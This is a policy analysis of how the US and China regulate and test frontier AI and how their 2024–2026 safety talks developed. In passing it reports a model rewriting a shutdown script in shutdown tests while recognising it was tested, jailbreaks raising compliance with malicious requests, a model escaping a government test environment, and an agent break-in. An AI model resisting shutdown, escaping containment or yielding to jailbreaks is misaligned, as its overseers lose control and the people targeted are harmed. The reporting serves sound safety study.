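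The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models with Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, and found that none had crossed a red line. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the tests were becoming more like British and American ones in both the risks they covered and the methods they used (AI Frontiers). An update in February 2026 added tests of agents that expand their own memory and tools.

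The framework would matter more if it were binding. Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to give it access to a model before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The laboratory also builds models that compete with theirs, so the companies might reasonably hesitate to show it unreleased work. CAISI cannot compel access either, but it does not sell models.

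The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025, brings together Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, Tsinghua University and other institutions. The Chinese word translated as "association" in its name literally means "network". Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

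In 2025 AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It was mainly a way for China to take part in international discussions, rather than a body that tests models. That July it held the Shanghai conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). CnAISDA has eminent people and useful connections, but developers don't have to show it their models before release.

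### What the tests have found

Several organisations in China and abroad have tested Chinese models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They differ in who funds them, who chooses the models and how much they publish.

| Tests | Who runs them | Who chooses the models | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform | Concordia AI | Concordia AI | Risk scores and trends |
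| Assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Concordia AI, paid by DeepSeek | DeepSeek | A report on a named model |
| AI Safety Benchmark | CAICT, under the industry ministry | Companies that register | Anonymous results |
| Evaluation of DeepSeek models | CAISI, in the US Commerce Department | CAISI | A report on named models |

Concordia's monitoring platform uses standard test questions and red-teaming to give models a Risk Index score for cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an earlier set of results, reported that the highest score so far had risen within a year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models scored consistently low in every area. The cyber offence scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell.

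In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In July it launched a new version of the platform and found that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had passed a key threshold (Concordia AI). The 2026 edition of its yearly survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, came out the same month.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examines one model much more closely. Concordia designed and ran the tests and agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas Concordia tested. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also beat human baselines on some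 biology tests and might help with practical laboratory problems.

The model's safeguards were a bigger concern than its abilities. Jailbreaks that adapted to its defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails of the kind DeepSeek could run on its own service recovered between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. In tests of whether the model would accept being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia warns that the model often recognised this kind of test, so the 40% is not a reliable forecast of its behaviour in ordinary use.

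DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so anyone can download them and run the model without its guardrails. A moderately capable model with public weights can therefore be riskier in practice than a stronger one that a company keeps behind its own filters. The assessment came out on 26 November, when the public had probably been using the model for more than three months, since the 0813 in its name appears to be its release date. Even so, a leading Chinese lab paid an outside organisation to look for catastrophic risks and publicly accepted unflattering results, although no Chinese rule required it to.

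CAICT has closer ties to the government, but its published tests are less informative about catastrophic risk. In February 2026 it expanded its AI Safety Benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT invites companies to register for the tests, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would publish results on the rest. CAICT does not name the models, so customers cannot use the results to avoid those that perform badly.

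In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation in which DeepSeek's R1-0528, given a common jailbreak, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI is part of a government that wants customers to prefer American AI, and R1-0528 is now well over a year old. But Concordia, a Chinese organisation without that motive, also gave American models lower risk scores, so the finding that American models were better protected against misuse is fairly solid for the models they tested.

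American models are not necessarily safer in every way, as their break-ins in 2026 showed. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, also got round the limits of a British government test environment in August.

### Chips and safety testing

Several people at Chinese labs told Graylin that American chip restrictions make AI less safe because a lab short of computing power has less to spare for testing. They argued that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese labs have more chips, since labs with few resources are more likely to cut corners.

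The argument is reasonable for some kinds of safety work. OpenAI's monitoring needs a lot of computing power, so a Chinese lab that copied it would have to give up a good deal of research or customer service. Graylin reports that engineers at Chinese labs may already be spending extra time adapting models to Chinese chips. Huawei's are roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones.

Supporters of the restrictions reply that the policy is meant to slow Chinese labs down. A lab with less computing power develops dangerous abilities more slowly, which leaves everyone more time to prepare. They can also point out that nothing would oblige a Chinese lab to use extra chips for safety. Even if it used 6% of them that way, the share Anthropic reported for one week in July, about 94% would go to other work.

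The reply is stronger. According to Graylin, Chinese labs still train their frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia chips, accessed through partners abroad, so they can find computing power for what they consider most important. Some of the most useful safety measures also need hardly any chips. With the hardware it already has, a lab can write down which abilities it considers too dangerous to release, or let outsiders test a model before launch. Chip restrictions may explain why a Chinese lab monitors less than OpenAI does, but not why it has no published safety framework.

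### Content and catastrophe compared

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Must a company test what its chatbot says? | No general requirement | Yes, before filing and after important updates |
| Must a frontier lab have a plan for catastrophic risk? | Yes for large developers in California; New York and Illinois follow in 2027 | No specific requirement |
| Does a government body test for dangerous abilities before release? | Yes, if the company agrees | CAICT offers voluntary tests, but little shows that they come before release |
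| Can officials take a model offline? | Yes, through export controls in at least one case | Yes, by suspending a public service |

The two countries differ most in how they regulate what chatbots say. The First Amendment would prevent an American agency from requiring a chatbot to uphold official values, and few Americans would want it to. Both governments leave most work on catastrophic risk voluntary. On the available evidence, American labs do more of this work than Chinese ones, and California has made part of it compulsory. A Chinese expert can reasonably ask why American labs should be trusted to test their own models for help with biological weapons, but the question applies at least as much to Alibaba and DeepSeek.

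China could close part of this gap faster than the United States could write a federal law. TC260 could add questions about weapons to the standard used for filing, and a new chatbot would then have to pass them before launch. The test would still not cover models that a lab uses only internally or open weights that nobody has turned into a public service, and a catastrophe might well begin with either.

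## How the misreading affects talks between the two governments

In 2026 the United States and China resumed official talks on AI and reached several agreements, although Congress had still not passed an AI statute. The Chinese view that the United States has no AI regulation did not prevent the talks or the agreements. It could have made the talks slower or less useful, but this is hard to establish because the governments publish only short statements and the experts meet in private.

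### The official record

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with the CAC and other agencies in support. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two sides issued no joint statement and agreed on no specific project. Some Americans complained privately that Beijing had sent mostly generalist diplomats, who did not seriously discuss frontier risks. A few months later the United States held a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

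In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing, describes this as the only concrete agreement on AI between the two countries up to then.

Official talks on AI risks then stopped until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the trade negotiations with China, expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. They took about 18 weeks to begin.

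On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also covered AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit three days later, and by 26 September both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

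ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese text still uses "AI".

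| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Candid and constructive" talks; concern about misuse of AI, including by China | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" talks; objections to American restrictions |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent described a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | The leaders agreed to start a dialogue on AI |
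| Washington, September 2026 | An "SI Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As he described it, the agreement goes well beyond the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

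### Talks between experts

Track II meetings, including the Tsinghua and Brookings series, continued while the governments were not talking. Scientists from China and Western countries also issued joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which met in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Andrew Yao, one of CnAISDA's leaders, was among the Chinese signatories of its statements on red lines for AI.

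Chinese experts also lobbied for official talks. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called on the two governments to revive them. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference the following month. Washington had no federal AI statute and little apparent interest in AI safety at the time, so neither seems to have thought America had to regulate first.

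According to Geopolitechs, American participants in Track II talks argue that the two countries could work together on testing, standards and risk frameworks without sharing their models or sensitive technical details. They often suggest starting with red-teaming, biosecurity assessments and limits on AI agents' permissions. Some want both countries to build a "killing switch" into frontier systems so that people could always shut them down.

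Americans can also use Track II talks to correct the claim that their country has no AI regulation, and they usually try. The Geopolitechs writer thinks such discussions gradually help each side understand the other's concerns better. But Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet. Xiao wants them to be able to talk without worrying that doing so will make future travel or academic exchanges harder. If only a small group of regular participants hears the Americans' correction, it will do little to change opinion in the ministries.

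### What harm the misreading has done

The misreading could weaken American standing to propose safety measures. It evidently has some effect in Track II talks, where Chinese participants have asked why a country without a basic federal framework presents itself as the leader on AI safety. But there seems to be no public record of Beijing rejecting an official American proposal for this reason. China agreed to an incident channel within a week of Bessent announcing the American proposal for one, which suggests that the misreading need not stop Beijing from accepting such proposals.

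American officials have also caused some of this damage. During the Beijing summit, Bessent praised the leading labs for working with the government and added, "Everything has been voluntary by the companies." But California's frontier law had by then been in force for more than four months. A Chinese official who heard the American negotiator say this on television could reasonably have concluded that the labs had no legal duties.

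Some Chinese experts go further and argue that Washington should regulate its own labs before asking anything of China. This argument, too, is documented only in Track II dialogues. If Beijing adopted it as an official position, it could block the talks for years, because Bessent cannot promise an act of Congress. Xi made no such demand in the official Chinese account of the White House meeting, which Yicai published. He said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

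If Washington required a review before release, American officials would have their own reason to want similar requirements in China, as Geopolitechs points out. A review required only in the United States would slow American labs and could let Chinese ones catch up. Each government could therefore end up waiting for the other, and the misreading would give Beijing an easy justification for waiting.

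A third possible harm is that Chinese officials, finding no American ministry responsible for AI safety, overlook what the labs know. No documented case of this is known. Companies seem to have had little part in the official talks, and Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, call private-sector involvement a missing element of the planned alert system. But both governments chose who would negotiate, and Washington chose its Treasury. Some influential Chinese experts also know where the expertise is, including Xiao, who writes that much of the most advanced knowledge about frontier risks is in companies, universities and specialist safety groups.

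Chinese diplomats have also had chances to hear from the labs directly. On 23 September Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat. Both asked governments to set up shared reporting of AI incidents.

The best-documented problem is that the two sides often discuss different kinds of "safety". In the Track II meetings that Geopolitechs describes, the Chinese participants mostly raised chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance and copyright. The Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and whether future AI agents might escape control. Similarly, in the official talks in Geneva, the Americans raised misuse while the Chinese raised export controls.

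The misreading only partly explains this. Chinese officials would care about content and chips even if they knew California's law in detail. But someone who believes that safety means content rules, and that America has none, may see little point in asking an American about safety.

The risks that concern Chinese scholars and American safety researchers have begun to overlap more. During the Beijing summit in May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that the two countries should focus on high-risk problems, including cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous systems. That week the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial problems.

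The 2024 and 2026 talks suggest that the misreading has had a small effect on what the two governments agree to. When they met in Geneva in 2024, Biden's executive order on AI was in force and the White House was openly worried about AI risks, yet the meeting produced no concrete agreement. In September 2026, when Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails, the two countries agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. If Beijing had mainly wanted to see American regulation, the 2024 talks should have achieved more than the 2026 talks. Two rounds of talks cannot prove much, however, because a great deal else had changed between them, including the arrival of Mythos.

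### The American misreading of China

Some Americans make the opposite mistake and believe that China ignores AI safety, or cares only about censorship. Trump gave an example on the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi, when he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). But China has required public chatbots to go through a filing process since 2023. Hours after Trump's post, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that AI must develop "always under human control".

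Other Americans accept that Chinese officials talk about safety but doubt that they mean it. A contributor to *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a June 2026 ChinaFile forum, describes critics who expect Beijing to use talks as a cover for complaining about export controls. The contributor concedes that the critics may be right, and the Geneva meeting gives them some support. But governments often raise several grievances in the same meeting, so complaining about chips does not show that Chinese officials are insincere about biological weapons.

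The American misreading is partly true, because Chinese labs publish much less than American ones about catastrophic risk and China's binding rules mostly concern content. The mistake is to conclude that nobody in China is worth talking to. Asia Society finds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety experts, even at international meetings that both attended. Politics, as well as ignorance, may explain this, since an American official has little to gain at home from being seen with Chinese AI researchers. The people who test models for the two countries had built few working relationships by the time their leaders agreed to a dialogue.

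Each side also has a theory that the other's interest in safety is a tactic. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Some Chinese observers believe that Washington seeks guardrails when its own lead is small. Both theories may be partly true, but a negotiator who relies on either will find it easy to dismiss a sincere proposal.

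The American mistake could do more practical damage than the Chinese one. A Chinese expert who thinks America has no AI law can still find American labs' safety research online, and the labs are keen to talk about it. Much less Chinese safety work is available in English, so an American official who assumes it doesn't exist is unlikely to come across it.

### Chips, distrust and missing authority

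American chip controls have probably done more than the misreading to slow the talks. China objected to them in Geneva, and Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's main requests in September. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Xiao suggests avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

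Beijing nonetheless went ahead with both meetings, so chip controls do not explain everything either. They probably affect the content of the talks more than whether the talks happen. Many Chinese analysts suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back, and a new chip restriction in the week of a summit makes that suspicion look reasonable. The American government says openly that it wants to stay ahead. In June Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After the Beijing summit, Trump said it was hard to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing.

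Chinese observers also doubt that American promises will last. According to Geopolitechs, they worry that Congress or a later president could undo an agreement after China had made concessions. Some fear that Washington might use those concessions as evidence that China was not complying. They have good reason to doubt American promises, since Trump revoked Biden's executive order and the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president.

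The misreading overlaps with distrust of American commitments. A Chinese official who says "America has no AI law" may mean that nothing stops the next president from abandoning what this one agrees to. The official would be largely right, and citing California's law would do little to answer the concern, because no state can commit the United States to an agreement with China. A federal statute would help somewhat, because repealing a statute is harder than revoking an executive order.

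Trump's statements add to the uncertainty. On the day he posted that he wanted to leave AI as it was, he also told Xi, according to the Chinese account, that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI. A Chinese negotiator would have to guess which statement was American policy.

Asia Society, building on Paul Triolo's work, offers a less familiar explanation. It argues that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know how to test frontier models are not the ones with the power to act on the results. Talks can therefore produce an announcement from the leaders that nobody is in a position to carry out.

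On the American side, CAISI has the most experience of testing frontier models but cannot stop a release. It also has little political protection. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the president's new executive order. The Energy Department and its nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since 2024, but the Treasury has led the talks, with a small staff and little experience of working on AI.

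China's problem is similar. The Foreign Ministry represents the country in international AI talks but depends on outside experts for technical advice and cannot give orders to the CAC or the industry ministry. The CAC has power over companies but has concentrated on content and data. CnAISDA does not test models itself and has no authority over developers. CAISI therefore has no obvious Chinese counterpart, and the officials who meet in talks may have quite different jobs.

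The argument fits what happened after the September agreement. Two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government with one agency clearly in charge of frontier AI could have answered the staffing question quickly.

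Asia Society's explanation of why the Geneva talks ended is less convincing. It blames mainly the lack of technical institutions behind them, but the new American administration did not want talks on AI safety in 2025, and better-qualified officials would not have changed that. That lack also did not prevent the nuclear understanding in Lima or the agreement on military decisions that Bessent described, because leaders can accept a simple principle without testing any models. Political will therefore seems to decide whether the governments talk, and the shortage of people with both knowledge and power limits how far they get on technical questions.

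Beijing has another reason to be cautious about an exclusive arrangement with Washington, which could look like two powers deciding for everyone else. It wants the United Nations to play the central role in AI governance and presents itself as a voice for developing countries. In July it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Cai insists that AI governance must not become a closed club, and this objection would remain even if Congress passed a strict AI law.

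### Labs in the room and a comparison of duties

The most direct way to show Chinese officials what American labs do is to let the labs tell them. Asia Society argues that any agreement will need a way to hear from the companies as well as from CAISI and the Chinese institutes. A Chinese regulator would probably learn more from an OpenAI engineer explaining how the company monitors its models than from another list of American statutes. Chinese labs should take part too, since DeepSeek and Z.ai have dealt with some of the same problems.

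The labs are not neutral, however. Roytburg points out that a few wealthy companies could most easily meet the extensive testing and verification requirements that Amodei and Altman propose. Amodei has also written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, a view unlikely to be welcome in Beijing. Asia Society adds that close cooperation between the labs and the American government strengthens a Chinese belief that the labs are becoming part of the national security state, which is almost the opposite of the belief that nobody regulates them.

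The regular technical working group that Xiao proposes is probably the best arrangement. Engineers from the labs could explain their methods there, while governments kept control of any agreement. Xiao also suggests meeting online or in third countries, which would help researchers who worry about travel.

Comparing legal duties would address the misreading directly. Each government could fill in the same form, showing which companies have a duty, what they must do, who checks and what happens if they fail. The American form would list mostly state laws and voluntary federal testing, and the Chinese form mostly compulsory tests of what chatbots say. An official could read both in ten minutes, and doing so would correct some misconceptions about each country.

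Writing the comparison would cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets, because most of the rules are already public. The main difficulty is that the Trump administration wants to overturn state AI laws, so its negotiators may not want to present them to Beijing as an American achievement. Independent experts could write the comparison instead, though their version would have less authority.

### A shared vocabulary for incidents

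The new channel will work only if both governments agree on what counts as an incident. Bessent first said the channel would cover threats to national security, while the later announcements refer more broadly to "SI incidents" and "AI incidents". The Chinese guidelines on agents refer to "operational loss of control", which may mean only an everyday malfunction, but an American official who received a warning about "loss of control" might imagine something much worse.

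Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the two sides need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and procedures for emergencies. Sun thinks the channel could work without deep trust, because both sides need only accept that they share some weaknesses. Xiao says that without it, if a malfunctioning AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, the victim might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate before anyone had found the cause.

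The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which involved about 700 of OpenAI's agents, would be a useful case for the two governments to practise on. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them for defence, so the team used an open Chinese model. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, American officials would have needed to tell Beijing quickly that no person had ordered the attack, and Chinese officials would have needed some reason to believe them.

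The American government would also have to know about the incident first. No federal AI statute requires a lab to report one, and California's reporting duty probably would not have covered this break-in. Washington has promised to share such information with Beijing, but may depend on a lab to volunteer it. The lack of a federal statute, which Chinese critics complain about, could therefore directly weaken an agreement with China.

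Earlier crisis lines between the two countries have a poor record. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A shared vocabulary will not get officials to answer calls in a crisis, but regular drills might. Xiao has suggested joint or parallel exercises based on imagined AI incidents.

### Common tests and the fear of spying

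Bessent said in November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be valuable because officials who used the same tests could compare results without arguing over what "safety" means, but it would also involve what each country most wants to protect.

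Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint evaluations and red-teaming could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies and on sensitive industrial or government data. The fear is strongest for "white-box" testing, in which testers examine a model's weights, code or training data. "Black-box" testing, in which they only send the model questions and study its answers, exposes much less. But it makes promises harder to verify, because a developer could give the testers a safer version than the one it uses.

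American officials have the same fear about China. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system being assessed. Asia Society warns that people in Washington can easily interpret this as an attempt to obtain American technology. Even unlimited black-box access would worry American labs, because Chinese companies have been accused of training on American models' outputs.

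Cai supports exchanging methods for evaluation and red-teaming as long as the exchange is mutual and China does not have to join a system designed by the United States alone. As a workable compromise, the two countries could write a test together, each run it at home on its own models, and exchange summaries of the results without sharing the models. Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used British testing software on Chinese and foreign models, which shows that methods can be shared across borders.

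Neither government could be sure that the other had run the test honestly. Some kinds of deception would be difficult when a model's weights are public, because anyone can download the model and repeat the test. Since many leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, Washington could check more of Beijing's results than Beijing could of Washington's. Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for something in return, such as supervised black-box access to an American model.

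Biological misuse is probably a better subject to start with than cyber capabilities, because neither government wants terrorists to make a pathogen. Cyber capabilities are urgent, but each government suspects the other of hacking, and a good test of attacking ability may reveal what a government's own agencies can do. Biological test questions could themselves be dangerous, so the two sides might first exchange methods for designing and grading them. The ChinaFile contributor suggests that, as another early step, both countries screen orders for synthetic DNA, which requires no access to models.
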